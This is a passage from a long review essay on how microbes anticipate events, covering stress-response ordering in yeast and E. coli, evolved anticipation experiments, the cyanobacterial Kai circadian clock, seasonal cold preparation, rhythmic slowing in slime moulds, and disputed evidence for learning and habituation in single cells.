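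Mitchell calls this loss "extinction", as in Pavlov's dogs. Yitzhak Pilpel, who supervised the work, makes the same comparison in the Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead*: "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning, but the end result is similar." Extinction in the bacteria is stronger evidence than the loss of the warmth response, because three lines lost the response and its benefit had been measured.

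### The stresses of wine-making

Yeast in fermenting grape juice goes through a more dangerous sequence of conditions. Fermentation heats the juice, sometimes to lethal temperatures, and produces alcohol. When the glucose runs out, the cells switch to respiring the alcohol, which exposes them to reactive oxygen.

Mitchell gave yeast a mild dose of one stress followed by a severe dose of another, and compared its survival with that of yeast given only the severe dose. Each figure below is the first group's survival divided by the second's.

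| Mild stress first | Then severe heat | Then severe alcohol | Then severe oxidative stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 31.4 | 4.0 | 45.5 |
| Alcohol | 3.1 | 5.3 | 28.7 |
| Oxidative stress | 1.5 | below 0.1 | 18.4 |

For every pair of stresses, protection was stronger in the order that wine-making follows. Mild heat improved survival of later oxidative stress about 45-fold, while the reverse order improved survival only 1.5-fold. Mild oxidative stress made yeast far more likely to die in alcohol. The difference was small for heat and alcohol, with a 4.0-fold improvement in the wine-making order and 3.1-fold in reverse. Oddly, mild heat protected yeast against oxidative stress better than mild oxidative stress did, though this depends on how strong each "mild" dose was.

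A general increase in stress resistance would not produce this pattern, and osmotic stress gave almost no protection against oxidative stress (1.06-fold). But an uneven overlap between the heat and oxidative stress responses could produce it. Heat switched on genes for both stresses, while oxidative stress did not significantly switch on the heat-specific genes.

Mitchell tested whether yeast needs those extra genes to survive heat. Of 29 strains that each lacked one of the genes, 19 survived oxidative stress less well than normal yeast, but none was significantly worse at surviving heat. This is the best evidence that the genes prepare yeast for a later danger. It isn't conclusive, because another gene can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

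### What early preparation costs

Work on yeast in a mixture of glucose and galactose directly measures how much growth a cell gives up while it waits, which neither of Mitchell's cases does. Yeast prefers glucose, and in the textbook account it switches on its galactose genes only when the glucose is gone, then stops growing while it makes the enzymes.

*Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* compares 43 natural strains, whose pauses in growth ranged from zero to nine hours. The researchers followed gene activity in 15 of them and found that the strains with short pauses started switching the genes on earlier, but did not switch them on faster. BC187 began about three hours before its glucose ran out, while YJM978 showed no visible response until 1.7 hours afterwards.

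When the two strains grew together, BC187 fell behind by 0.17 doublings an hour in the last stretch before the glucose ran out. Afterwards it gained 0.38 doublings an hour until the other strain reached the same level of gene activity. At those rates, BC187 makes up for each hour of preparation in about 27 minutes. The researchers also switched on the galactose genes in a laboratory strain, using a hormone that otherwise has no effect on yeast. That strain also grew more slowly on glucose and then had a head start on galactose, which links both the harm and the benefit to these genes. Across the natural strains, the presence of galactose slowed growth in low glucose by up to 60 percent.

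When the researchers held the two sugars at a constant ratio, BC187 settled at a constant, intermediate level of gene activity. Its simple mechanism responded to the current mixture, and nothing in the result suggests that it tracked how fast the glucose was falling. If a little glucose kept trickling in, the strain would keep preparing indefinitely for a shortage that never came. Selection seems to have set different strains at different points on this trade-off, perhaps because some come from places where glucose runs out more often.

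### Attempts to create anticipation

In all the natural cases, researchers have to reconstruct the history that produced the response. An experimenter can avoid this by creating the history. Mitchell tried this by exposing cultures of *E. coli* every day to maltose and then to a heat shock that initially killed half the cells. In a parallel experiment, lactose followed the maltose. Control cultures got both conditions at once.

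After 113 daily cycles, maltose did not help the cells survive heat and did not switch on the lactose genes. The heat-shocked cultures had become more resistant to heat at all times, but so had their controls. All the cultures also grew better on glycerol, the background food. Mitchell suggests that these simpler improvements spread first because they gave a larger benefit. All eight evolved strains that Mitchell sequenced carried exactly the same mutation, which suggests that cells had passed between cultures that were supposed to be separate. The experiment may therefore have included fewer independent attempts than it seemed.

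A group at the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle succeeded in evolving anticipation in yeast, as *Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales* (2017) reports. Once every ten generations, the group exposed the yeast to caffeine as a cue, at a dose that had no effect on growth, and then to 5-FOA, a toxin that killed about 80 percent of the cells.

Yeast needs the enzyme Ura3 to make uracil, a component of RNA. Ura3 also converts the toxin, 5-FOA, into a compound that gets into RNA and DNA and poisons the cell. The easiest way to survive the toxin is therefore to lose the enzyme, but the researchers grew the yeast without uracil between rounds, so cells without Ura3 could not grow. Cells could still survive by keeping the enzyme and protecting themselves when they met caffeine.

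Such cells appeared within 50 to 150 generations. *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future* (López García de Lomana and Baliga, 2017) compares this with Pavlov's dogs and says the yeast "learned" the pattern, although the anticipation is inherited.

Some of the lines started from an engineered yeast in which the enzyme Ura3 was attached to a protein that cells can move into peroxisomes, small compartments inside the cell. In a few of these lines, caffeine came to protect the cells by triggering this move, which kept the enzyme away from the toxin. Other lines lacked the attachment but still anticipated the toxin, so caffeine must have protected them in another way.

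In *Autophagy as a Mechanism for Adaptive Prediction-Mediated Emergence of Drug Resistance*, Nivedita, Aitchison and Baliga (2021) propose that caffeine had come to trigger autophagy, the process by which a cell digests and recycles its own parts. Autophagy slows growth, which may help a cell survive the toxin. Using a fluorescent sensor, they found that caffeine triggered autophagy in the generations that anticipated the toxin, but not in the original yeast or after the anticipation had gone. The genetic evidence is much weaker, because the mutated genes were no more closely connected to autophagy than chance would predict (p = 0.9). Autophagy genes interact with 1,886 of yeast's 6,604 genes, so almost any set of mutations will include some that are connected to it. The paper describes no experiment that blocks autophagy to see whether the anticipation disappears.

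Almost all the lines eventually lost the anticipation as mutants with permanent resistance took over. One line had it by generation 100 and had lost it by generation 200. Although the easiest route to permanent resistance was closed off, many of the mutants had mutations in other genes of the uracil pathway, which probably reduced the amount of toxin they processed without stopping them from making uracil.

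The comparison helps explain Mitchell's failure, because general heat resistance was available from the start in that experiment and had no disadvantage. *Drug delivery dynamics dictate evolution of bacterial antibiotic responses* reports a more recent experiment in which *E. coli* also evolved a permanent solution. The bacteria carried a pump that removes the antibiotic tetracycline, along with a repressor that keeps the pump off until the drug appears. When the researchers periodically gave large, sudden doses, every population broke the repressor and left the pump on. According to a mathematical model, this happened because a cell that waits for the drug cannot make enough pumps in time. A reliable earlier cue would solve that problem, but a single mutation can break the repressor, and the pump then stays on without any cue.

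How a lineage's genes are already connected may also matter. Couce (2024), in *Regulatory networks may evolve to favor adaptive foresight*, notes that a typical transcription factor in *E. coli* regulates seven genes, so one mutation can change many traits together. Couce discusses new evidence that regulatory networks may have evolved so that one mutation helps in several conditions that tend to occur together. Biologists have generally expected such linked changes to slow adaptation, since most of them will be unhelpful. If networks did evolve this way, a lineage may evolve some anticipations more easily than others, and the pairing of maltose with heat was perhaps one of the harder ones.

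### Microbes that cause disease

Infection is a likely place to find anticipation, because a microbe spreading through a body meets the same tissues and defences in roughly the same order each time. Immune cells, for instance, kill microbes with a burst of reactive oxygen, and a microbe that starts protecting itself only when the burst arrives may be too late.

*Candida albicans* is a yeast that usually lives harmlessly in the mouth and gut but sometimes invades the bloodstream. Mitchell's thesis cites work in which the fungus made more of an antioxidant enzyme as it changed to the thread-like form associated with exposure to blood plasma. The researchers suggested that the enzyme prepares the fungus for immune cells. *Glucose-enhanced oxidative stress resistance*, a later study of the same species, describes a response to glucose that protects the fungus against oxidative stress and improves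 its fitness during infections that spread through the body.

Heat switches on the oxidative stress response in baker's yeast but not in *C. albicans*. This may be because *C. albicans* lives in a warm body almost all the time, so warmth is a poor predictor of what comes next. Glucose may be a better one. Like many explanations in this field, this one is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

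Anticipation could also make infections harder to treat. Nivedita and colleagues suggest that if some condition in the body comes to trigger a general survival response, more cells will live through each dose of a drug, giving the population more time to produce a mutant with full resistance. They propose using drugs that suppress autophagy to prevent this. In their yeast, temporary protection came before permanent resistance, which fits their suggestion but would also fit if permanent resistance was going to evolve whether or not cells had temporary protection, and just took longer.

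### How common is it, and who chose the ecology?

Mitchell and colleagues concluded from their two cases that anticipation of this kind "may be ubiquitous in biology". Two cases are weak evidence of how common it is, especially because the researchers looked where anticipation was likely.

Navneet Rai, Minseung Kim and Ilias Tagkopoulos tested this more broadly in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*. They used published studies to map where along the gut each of seven nutrients (glucose, galactose, fructose, lactose, maltose, trehalose and oleic acid) is most plentiful. If one nutrient peaks before another, the first should switch on the genes for using the second. They then grew *E. coli* on each nutrient and measured its response.

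Sixty-seven percent of the predicted anticipatory responses appeared, compared with 83 percent (15 of 18) of the predicted responses classed as homeostatic. None of three cases fitted a "random" pattern, in which a nutrient from late in the gut would switch on genes for an early one.

The 67 percent is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the number of predictions behind it. Suppose a set of genes can go up, go down or stay the same, and a guess has a one-in-three chance of being right. Someone guessing blindly would get at least two-thirds right 26 percent of the time with three predictions, but only 4 percent of the time with nine.

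The comparison with homeostatic responses is also less clear than it looks, because Rai and colleagues use that term for cases where one nutrient affects the genes for another with a similar distribution along the gut. When a cell meets one sugar and switches on the genes for a second found in the same places, it behaves as if it recognised the place rather than reacting to the second sugar. The higher figure may therefore be evidence for hidden-state inference, and it is of little use for judging how well plain reaction explains the bacterium.

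One of the failed predictions was that galactose would switch on the maltose genes, because galactose is plentiful early in the gut and maltose late. Galactose instead turns those genes down. Rai and colleagues treated the bacteria with a chemical that causes random mutations, screened 455 colonies, and found some in which galactose had the predicted effect. In three mutants they traced the change to a particular mutation, and repairing it restored the normal response. These mutants had the anticipatory response, but did 12 to 20 percent worse than ordinary *E. coli* in competition.

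The researchers conclude that this anticipation never evolved because it reduces fitness too much. Their results give some reason to doubt this. The mutants did about equally badly whether maltose came an hour after galactose or at the same time, and in the second case there was no early preparation that could have harmed them. A general handicap would explain this better. The chemical may have left other mutations in these strains, and two of the three had changes in *crp*, a gene that controls many others besides those for maltose.

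Mitchell also used galactose, as a control. It did not prepare cells for maltose, and Mitchell took this as evidence that the response to lactose was specific to the sugar that comes first in nature. But on Rai and colleagues' map of the gut, galactose also comes before maltose, so the cells' lack of response to it would be a failure to anticipate.

The most serious weakness in the evidence from natural cases is that researchers know much less about where microbes live than about their genes, so they can often find an ecology to fit a result. The map of the gut came from a handful of studies, including work on rats, calves and piglets, and for some nutrients it relied on the levels or activity of enzymes because nobody had measured the nutrient itself. When a prediction failed, Rai and colleagues could blame either the map or the burden of preparing, so it is hard to see what would count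 against the theory. Even the response to warmth has another possible explanation, since warm ponds hold less oxygen than cold ones. Tagkopoulos and colleagues proposed inferring a microbe's natural environment from its responses in the laboratory. That could suggest useful hypotheses, but an environment inferred this way can't then serve as evidence that the responses are anticipation.

The search in *Shewanella* described earlier found almost nothing, which can happen when the pairs of conditions aren't chosen for their ecology. The caffeine experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the order of events themselves. For natural cases, the best remedy is to settle on an account of the organism's ecology before looking at its genes. Mitchell's thesis points to champagne yeasts as a good test, because they ferment at low temperatures and reach high levels of alcohol. If the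 order of stresses shaped the response, heat should protect these yeasts against oxidative stress less well than it protects other wine yeasts, and alcohol should protect them at least as well.

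## Anticipation by internal clocks

Every cell described so far began preparing just after an outside signal, such as warmth, lactose or caffeine. A cell can prepare for sufficiently regular events without such a signal. The sun rises every 24 hours, so a cell that keeps time can start preparing for dawn in complete darkness. Its cue is the state of its own chemistry, which earlier light has synchronized with the day.

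The simplest timer would work like an hourglass, starting at dusk and running out some hours later. It would need another dusk to restart. A circadian clock keeps cycling without outside signals. *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?* (Jabbur and Johnson, 2025) gives two further criteria for a circadian clock: light-dark cycles can set it, and its period stays close to 24 hours when the temperature changes.

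### A clock made of three proteins

The best-understood circadian clock belongs to the cyanobacterium *Synechococcus elongatus*. Its central part is the protein KaiC, six copies of which form a double ring. Each copy has two sites that can hold a phosphate group, one on the amino acid threonine and one on serine. KaiC adds and removes these groups itself, using ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for most of a cell's work. Hu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock*, describe the daily cycle:

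1. During the day, the protein KaiA attaches to KaiC and speeds up the adding of phosphate, first to the threonine and then to the serine.
2. Around dusk, when both sites are full, KaiC changes shape and exposes a place where the protein KaiB can attach.
3. During the night, KaiB and KaiC together trap KaiA. Without KaiA's help, KaiC loses phosphate faster than it gains it, again from the threonine first.
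4. Before dawn, KaiC has lost both groups. It returns to its original shape and releases KaiA and KaiB, and the cycle starts again.

Because the threonine changes first in both directions, a KaiC molecule with phosphate only on its threonine is gaining phosphate, and one with phosphate only on its serine is losing it. The two halves of the cycle therefore differ chemically even when KaiC holds the same amount of phosphate.

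In 2005, researchers mixed the three proteins with ATP in a test tube and got a steady daily rhythm. *Monomer-Shuffling and Allosteric Transition in KaiC Circadian Oscillation* points out that the mixture contained no DNA or messenger RNA, so the rhythm does not depend on switching genes on and off. In a living cell, KaiC also represses its own gene, which strengthens the rhythm.

The clock affects the rest of the cell mainly through the protein SasA, which attaches to KaiC when KaiC is rich in phosphate. SasA then activates RpaA, a transcription factor that controls many genes for photosynthesis and metabolism. In cells without SasA or RpaA, KaiC keeps cycling but most genes lose their daily rhythm.

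Light sets the clock indirectly. Photosynthesis changes the cell's energy supply and chemical balance, and these changes speed up or slow down KaiC's cycle. But a good clock can't follow every such change. *Environmental and molecular noise buffering by the cyanobacterial clock in individual cells* notes that it has to adjust to the seasons and still keep the right time on a cloudy day.

### Competitions between clocks

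Circadian clocks are common, but that doesn't prove they are useful. One early study reported that fruit flies live longest on a 24-hour cycle, though the same laboratory could not repeat the result. Ouyang, Andersson and colleagues (1998), in *Resonating circadian clocks enhance fitness in cyanobacteria*, tested whether clocks are useful more directly, by having strains with different clocks compete in the same flask.

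The normal strain's clock took about 25 hours per cycle when left to run freely. Changes to a single amino acid in KaiC gave one mutant a 23-hour clock and another a 30-hour clock. All three strains grew equally fast on their own. The researchers mixed them in pairs and kept them for 27 days in cycles of either 22 or 30 hours, half light and half dark. In every pairing, the strain whose clock was closer to the length of the light cycle outcompeted the other.

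In a 24-hour cycle, the normal strain quickly beat the 30-hour mutant. The clocks of the normal strain and the 23-hour mutant were each about an hour off from the cycle, and in two contests between them the normal strain had a slight advantage in one and none in the other. In constant light, both strains in each pair survived. The researchers repeated the contest with the 30-hour mutant in a device that keeps cell density constant. The normal strain rose from 52 to 96 percent of the population in 15 days of 24-hour cycles, and fell from 52 to 5 percent in 15 days of 30-hour cycles.

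A mutation that simply made cells unhealthy would not let them win in any light cycle. As a further check, Ouyang and colleagues put the normal KaiC gene back into the 30-hour mutant, which could then compete successfully in a 24-hour cycle.

These competitions don't show how a mismatched clock does harm, and the researchers could not rule out that the strains released substances that slowed each other's growth. *Costs of Clock-Environment Misalignment in Individual Cyanobacterial Cells* (2016) followed single cells under a microscope and found a more specific cause. Unexpected darkness stopped growth in a small share of cells, those whose clocks were at morning. Cells also grow fastest in the morning, so they seem to give up some protection against darkness when darkness is least likely. A mathematical model based on these measurements predicts that the clock helps only if the light cycle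 is very regular and close to the clock's own period. This resembles the earlier result that preparation helps only if the cue is reliable enough.

Mark Woelfle and colleagues disabled the clock. Vanderbilt University's *Testing the fitness of biological clocks* (2004) reports that normal cells grew much faster than clockless ones in a 24-hour cycle, and outgrew a strain with a weakened clock by a smaller margin. In constant light, the clockless cells grew slightly faster than both. Carl Johnson, who directed the work, suggests that the clock keeps shutting down photosynthesis to prepare for night. If so, the shutdown is wasted when night doesn't come, as we would expect of an anticipatory response.

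Selection can act on this waste. In the experiment described in *Mutations in the circadian cycle drive adaptive plasticity in cyanobacteria*, cyanobacteria spent 1,200 generations in constant light, and mutations in the control of the clock produced a strain with far higher fitness. By contrast, *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* (Jabbur, Dani and colleagues, 2024) reports that fruit flies still had working clocks after more than 600 generations in constant light. The flies' clocks may have other uses, or the experiment may have been too short.

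### Preparing for winter

Many plants and animals use day length to prepare for the seasons. Jabbur and Johnson explain that this is a good cue because the shortest day comes about one month before the coldest air and two months before the coldest water.

Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson (2024), in *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons*, tested whether *S. elongatus* uses it too. They kept cells at a constant 30 °C for eight days, with 8, 12 or 16 hours of light a day. They then kept the cells ice-cold for various lengths of time and counted how many could still form colonies. Two to three times as many survived after 8-hour days as after 12-hour or 16-hour days. The cells had not been exposed to cold before the test, so only the pattern of light could have prepared them.

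The timing of light seems to have mattered more than the smaller amount of it on short days. A strain without the three Kai genes received as little light on short days as normal cells did, but day length had no effect on its survival. The strain could still become hardier, since a day at 20 °C helped it survive. Normal cells also survived better after short days than after long ones at all three brightness levels tested.

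A single short day had no effect, and the full effect took at least four short days, during which the cells went through about 3.2 generations. Some record of the number of short days must therefore pass from mother to daughter cells, though Jabbur and Johnson say the mechanism is still unknown.

Part of the protection probably comes from the cell membrane. Cold makes membranes stiffer, and cells can offset this by making more unsaturated fats, which keep the membrane fluid. Short days raised the level of these fats about as much as a day at 20 °C did in cells that had been kept on 12-hour days. In clockless cells, cooling raised the level but short days did not. Day length also changed the activity of 708 genes in normal cells, about a quarter of the total, compared with 384 in clockless cells.

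The cells may instead have been coping with long nights. A photosynthetic cell gets no energy from light in the dark, so a response that helps it through a 16-hour night would be useful immediately and might protect it from cold by accident. One of the genes that short days switched on helps cells store energy as glycogen, which they need in the dark. Short days also tended to activate genes that cold or salty water switches on. Jabbur and colleagues suggest that the seasonal response evolved from older responses to stress. They tested survival only in cold, so short days might protect against cold in particular or make cells hardier in general. They also studied only one species.

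### Whose anticipation is it?

In *Even a Single Bacterial Cell Can Sense the Seasons Changing* (Quanta Magazine, 2024), Luísa Jabbur said the idea had at first seemed "very nonsensical" because a season is so much longer than a bacterium's life. *S. elongatus* can divide every five to six hours in constant light. On short days it divides more slowly, completing 3.2 generations in four days, or one every 30 hours. Even at that rate, 24 to 48 generations separate the shortest day from the coldest weather, so only the descendants of the cells alive on that day will meet the cold.

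Jabbur and colleagues answer that selection acts on the lineage rather than on the individual cell. This makes sense especially for a bacterium, which leaves no parent behind when it divides. Each daughter inherits part of the old membrane and whatever records the short days. A lineage that prepares for winter can leave more descendants in spring even if the cells that first responded to the short days never experienced the cold.

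However, the response may not need to anticipate cold months ahead. When the researchers moved cells from short days to constant light or constant darkness, the cells' advantage was no longer statistically significant after 24 hours. Each division also dilutes the fats that earlier generations made. If protection takes about four days to build up and fades quickly, starting two months early does little good. Short days may instead signal that it is already winter, when severe cold could come at any time. Each cell would then be preparing for cold that it or its next few generations might meet. The *E. coli* case has the same ambiguity, since warmth could mean either that oxygen will soon fall or that the cell is already in a gut.

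On either reading, the anticipation is spread across many generations of cells. The response evolved through selection among distant ancestors, recent ancestors experienced the short days that triggered it, and the cells that benefit may not exist yet.

### A slime mould that slowed down on time

The period of the Kai clock is built into its proteins, but the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* may be able to pick up a new rhythm from experience. In *Amoebae anticipate periodic events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) let pieces of it crawl along narrow lanes at 26 °C and 90 percent humidity. They then exposed it to three ten-minute pulses of cooler, drier air at regular intervals, and it slowed down each time. After the third pulse, they kept the air warm and humid.

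Many of the slime moulds slowed down again when the fourth pulse would have come. With pulses an hour apart, 30 percent slowed at one of the missing pulses, 20 percent at two and 10 percent at three, while 40 percent did not slow at any. Across intervals from 30 to 90 minutes, about 40 to 50 percent responded. The researchers measured position only every ten minutes, and a slime mould's speed varies naturally, so some of these slowdowns may be coincidences, especially at the shorter intervals. But the average speed of 43 slime moulds dropped significantly at the first missing pulse.

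The response soon faded, but a single new pulse could bring it back. In one set of trials, 33 to 63 percent of the organisms slowed down an hour after the new pulse, depending on when it came. This looks like recall, because a single pulse contains no information about the interval. Saigusa and colleagues are cautious about calling it recall because the response returned with the 60-minute interval but not with 40 or 80 minutes.

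Their explanation relies on chemical rhythms that the slime mould already has. Suppose it contains many oscillators with different periods, and each one's position in its cycle, θ, runs from 0 to 1. An oscillator with frequency ω follows

dθ/dt = ω + αH(t) sin(2πθ) + noise,

where H(t) is 1 during a pulse and 0 otherwise, and α is the strength of the pulse. Each oscillator speeds up movement near θ = 0 and slows it near θ = ½. The middle term is positive before θ = ½ and negative after it, so a pulse pushes every oscillator towards the slow point.

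An oscillator whose period matches the interval between pulses is back near the slow point when the next pulse arrives, and gets another push in the same direction. After three pulses, many of these oscillators are in step. They reach the slow point together when the fourth pulse is due, and the slime mould slows down.

The oscillators in this model do not influence each other. Only the pulses synchronize them, and afterwards those with slightly different frequencies drift out of phase, which hides the rhythm. Oscillators with exactly the same frequency stay in phase, so one more pulse can realign these groups and make the slowing reappear. The model reproduces both results, but nobody had identified the chemicals involved.

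It is unclear whether another laboratory has repeated the experiment. *Memristive model of amoeba's learning* (2008) reproduces the behaviour with an electronic circuit, which shows that a simple mechanism could produce it but does not confirm the original result. There is also no evidence that slowing down early helps the slime mould. Saigusa and colleagues acknowledge that conditions in nature rarely change at regular intervals of 30 to 90 minutes. They take the early slowing as a sign of a general ability to learn rhythms, but it could equally be a side effect of having many oscillators.

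### What a clock leaves out

The phosphate on KaiC tracks the time of day, even in a dark incubator. The match can be wrong, as it was in the mutants, and light can correct it. Rosen requires that changes in a model correspond to changes in the thing it models, and this tracking comes closer to meeting that requirement than the link between warmth and respiration does. It also resembles what the internal model principle in control theory describes about how a controller copes with regular disturbances.

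But the Kai clock tracks only the cycle of day and night, which the cell cannot change. The clock can therefore work without representing the cell's actions or their results, and no part of the known mechanism represents them. If the model is right, the slime mould's oscillators are similarly limited to tracking the interval between pulses.

The cell's activity affects the clock, since light sets it through photosynthesis, but this only helps to correct the time. If Johnson is right about constant light, a normal cell keeps shutting down photosynthesis every day, and nothing in the Kai cycle detects that the cell would grow faster without the shutdown. In the 1,200-generation experiment, the clock changed only through mutation and selection.

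## Anticipation learned within one lifetime

Unlike a cyanobacterium with its built-in clock, an organism that learns could drop a useless response within its own lifetime. It could also learn to anticipate events that none of its ancestors encountered.

Biologists agree that dogs and bees can learn to anticipate events. They have argued since the early twentieth century about whether single cells and brainless animals can too, mostly because many things besides learning can make a trained organism behave differently from an untrained one.

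### What an experiment has to rule out

Suppose an experimenter shines a light on a cell, gives it an electric shock a second later, and repeats this twenty times. By the end, the cell contracts as soon as the light comes on. It may have learned that light precedes shock, but sensitisation or a change in the chemistry of the water could produce the same result, and each of these alternatives needs its own control experiment.

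| Other explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The shocks made the cell more responsive to everything (sensitisation) | Cells that get the same lights and shocks at unrelated times |
| Repeated light is enough by itself | Cells that get only the lights |
| Repeated shock is enough by itself | Cells that get only the shocks, then one light |
| Training left something in the dish | Trained cells in a fresh dish, or untrained cells in the used one |
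| The cell is tired or damaged, if its response has declined | A different or stronger stimulus, which a tired cell would also ignore |

Psychologists use the word *pseudoconditioning* when the shocks alone produce what looks like a learned response to the light.

The group with unrelated lights and shocks is the most useful, because it deals with several alternatives at once. "Unrelated" is not the same as "never together". If the light and the shock never coincide, an animal can learn that the light means safety, which exaggerates the difference between the groups. The psychologist Robert Rescorla therefore scheduled the two stimuli independently, so that they coincided only by chance. The quantity that matters is

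ΔP = P(shock | light) − P(shock | no light),

which is the difference the light makes to the probability of a shock. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shock follows 80 percent of lights but also arrives in 80 percent of equally long periods without a light. Then ΔP is zero, and the light is useless as a cue however often the two have coincided. Gershman and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, point out that animals do not become conditioned in this situation.

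Learned anticipation also requires the cue to come before the event. Some well-known experiments don't meet this requirement, even if the cells learned something.

### Food on a wire

In 1952, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber reported that she had trained *Paramecium aurelia*, a ciliate that eats bacteria, to gather on a wire. She repeatedly lowered a wire into the culture, first coating it with bacteria on every third trial. After training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before, and more than in an untrained group. The cells might have just become used to the wire, so she ran a second experiment in which one group met only a clean wire, and that group showed no increase.

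Gelber studied the effect for about a decade. The cells did not approach the wire in the dark. They still responded three hours after training if the trials were widely spaced, but not if they were close together. Bees and people also remember better after spaced practice. In later work the response lasted up to 12 hours.

Donald Jensen, another psychologist who worked with *Paramecium*, objected that the wire had left food behind. He found that after training, bacteria were numerous near the wire but not farther away, and a cell needs no memory to stay where the food is. Gelber answered that she stirred the slide between trials, and that Jensen had used far denser bacteria than she had. Jensen replied that her stirring was not enough to disperse the bacteria.

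Katz and Deterline tested this in 1958. They reproduced Gelber's main result, but the response disappeared when they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"*, a review of the species' behaviour, treats this as evidence that leftover food explained the response.

Gershman and colleagues suggest another explanation, that stirring spreads bacteria everywhere, so the wire no longer predicts food and ΔP falls. An animal that had learned the association would then stop responding too. This could be right, but the cells would have had to unlearn the association from one stir, in the short time before the test, whereas in Rescorla's experiments the extra, unsignalled shocks came during training. James McConnell, a psychologist who trained flatworms, replied more simply to Katz and Deterline that even a well-trained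 rat might not run its maze just after being shaken.

Neither of Gelber's 1952 experiments included cells that were given the wire and the bacteria at separate times. Such a group would have tested for sensitisation and, if the bacteria were added at the same spot, for the effect of leftover food. Swapping cells between dishes would be an even better test. If untrained cells gathered on a clean wire in a dish where others had been trained, the cause would be in the dish, whereas if trained cells gathered on a clean wire in a fresh dish, it would be in the cells.

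Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning. Her critics did not refute her, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it can't show whether the cells changed or only their surroundings did. The bacteria were also already on the wire when it entered the water, so any cell that learned to approach the wire had learned where food was, not to anticipate a later event.

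### Vibrations and electric fields

A less famous experiment passes more of the tests. In 1979, Hennessey and colleagues trained *Paramecium caudatum* cells one at a time by pairing a vibration with an electric shock. The cells began making an avoidance response to the vibration. The interval between vibrations varied at random from 8 to 32 seconds, so keeping time would not have helped. Control cells, which got equal numbers of vibrations and shocks at independent, random moments, did not learn the response.

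In earlier experiments with shocks, training might have affected the results by altering the chemistry of the water. That cannot easily explain this result, because both groups received the same number of shocks.

*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* nevertheless lists two explanations as still open, pseudoconditioning and "associative sensitization". Pseudoconditioning seems too harsh a reading given the random control, although Hennessey and colleagues concluded only that it could not explain the whole effect. The random control cannot exclude associative sensitization, in which pairing strengthens a weak response that the vibration already triggers. But a change that depends on pairing is still associative learning as defined here, even if it is less impressive than linking a cue to a new response.

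So this experiment, rather than Gelber's, is probably the best evidence from *Paramecium*. It still needs to be repeated today, because other attempts to condition the species with shock or heat gave inconsistent results.

De la Fuente and colleagues reported conditioned movement in amoebae in 2019, and The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* describes a 2021 study that found it in three species. In an electric field, amoebae normally crawl towards the cathode, the negative electrode. When the researchers placed an attractive peptide at the anode, the cells began to move there instead. Afterwards, many of them still moved towards the anode in a field with no peptide.

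Ken Cheng, a biologist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that this was probably the best study of learning in single cells because "it got the amoeba to go against their natural tendencies". That counts against sensitisation, which should make a cell do more of what it already does and so send the amoebae to the cathode faster. Persistence in one direction is a more serious alternative. An amoeba that has been crawling one way has a front and a rear, and might keep going that way. Testing cells that had followed the peptide without any field, and were then exposed to the field for the first time, would show how much of the effect this explains.

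As with the wire, the field and the food were present together, so the cell could use the field to find the food without expecting anything later. *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence for timing in amoebae, reporting an effect that resembles the rhythmic slowing of *Physarum*. The slime mould has yet to show convincing associative learning, according to Chris Reid, who studies it.

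### How *Stentor* learns to ignore a tap

Habituation in single cells is much less controversial than association. *Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped cell up to a millimetre long. It anchors itself to a surface, feeds with its cilia, and contracts into a ball when something disturbs it. A contracted cell cannot feed, so contracting at every ripple would waste feeding time. If an experimenter taps the dish repeatedly, fewer and fewer cells contract.

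This shows that a single cell can store its experience and act on it later. It is not anticipation, because a cell that ignores a harmless tap benefits immediately by continuing to feed.

In the largest study so far, *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026), researchers at Harvard gave cells 60 taps at intervals of one, two or three minutes, let them rest for one to five hours, and then gave them 60 more. They tested 100 cells in each of 12 combinations of interval and rest, recording 144,000 responses. At one tap a minute, a typical cell's probability of contracting fell by half after about 11 taps, and most cells took between 3 and 27.

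Fatigue is an unlikely explanation. If contracting tired the cells, those that contracted most readily at the start should have stopped soonest, but the researchers found no significant connection between the two. A 1969 experiment also found that habituation depended on the number of taps, not the number of contractions.

**Sudden changes in single cells.** *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Makushok and colleagues, 2023) found that individual cells switch fairly abruptly from responding to not responding. Because they switch at different times, the average response of a dish of cells declines smoothly. The Harvard study confirmed the abrupt switching for taps a minute apart, but found more gradual changes within cells when the taps were two or three minutes apart.

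After a rest, the cells start contracting again, but they habituate faster the second time. With taps a minute apart and an hour's rest, they needed 36 percent fewer taps to reach the halfway point. One of the paper's reviewers said they had long suspected that the cells had only partly recovered. Such cells would have less habituating left to do, so they would seem to learn faster.

The researchers tested this with a simple argument. Let x be a single quantity inside the cell that records past taps, for example the amount of some modified protein. Taps, written u, change x, and x determines y, the probability of contracting:

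dx/dt = f(x, u), and y = g(x).

If each value of y corresponds to just one value of x, the speed at which y falls is

dy/dt = g′(x) f(x, u), with x = g⁻¹(y).

This depends only on y and the taps. So a cell that now has a 50 percent chance of contracting should habituate at the same speed in its first series of taps as in its second. Incomplete recovery would only make the cell start the second series further along the same curve.

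When the researchers plotted speed against y, the curves for the two series differed in all 12 conditions. A single quantity therefore isn't enough to explain the results, and the cell seems to keep a second, slower record that affects how fast it habituates. The sceptical reviewer found this convincing. The speeds partly depend on the choice of curve, because they come from smooth curves fitted to yes-or-no responses, but the consistency across conditions is reassuring.

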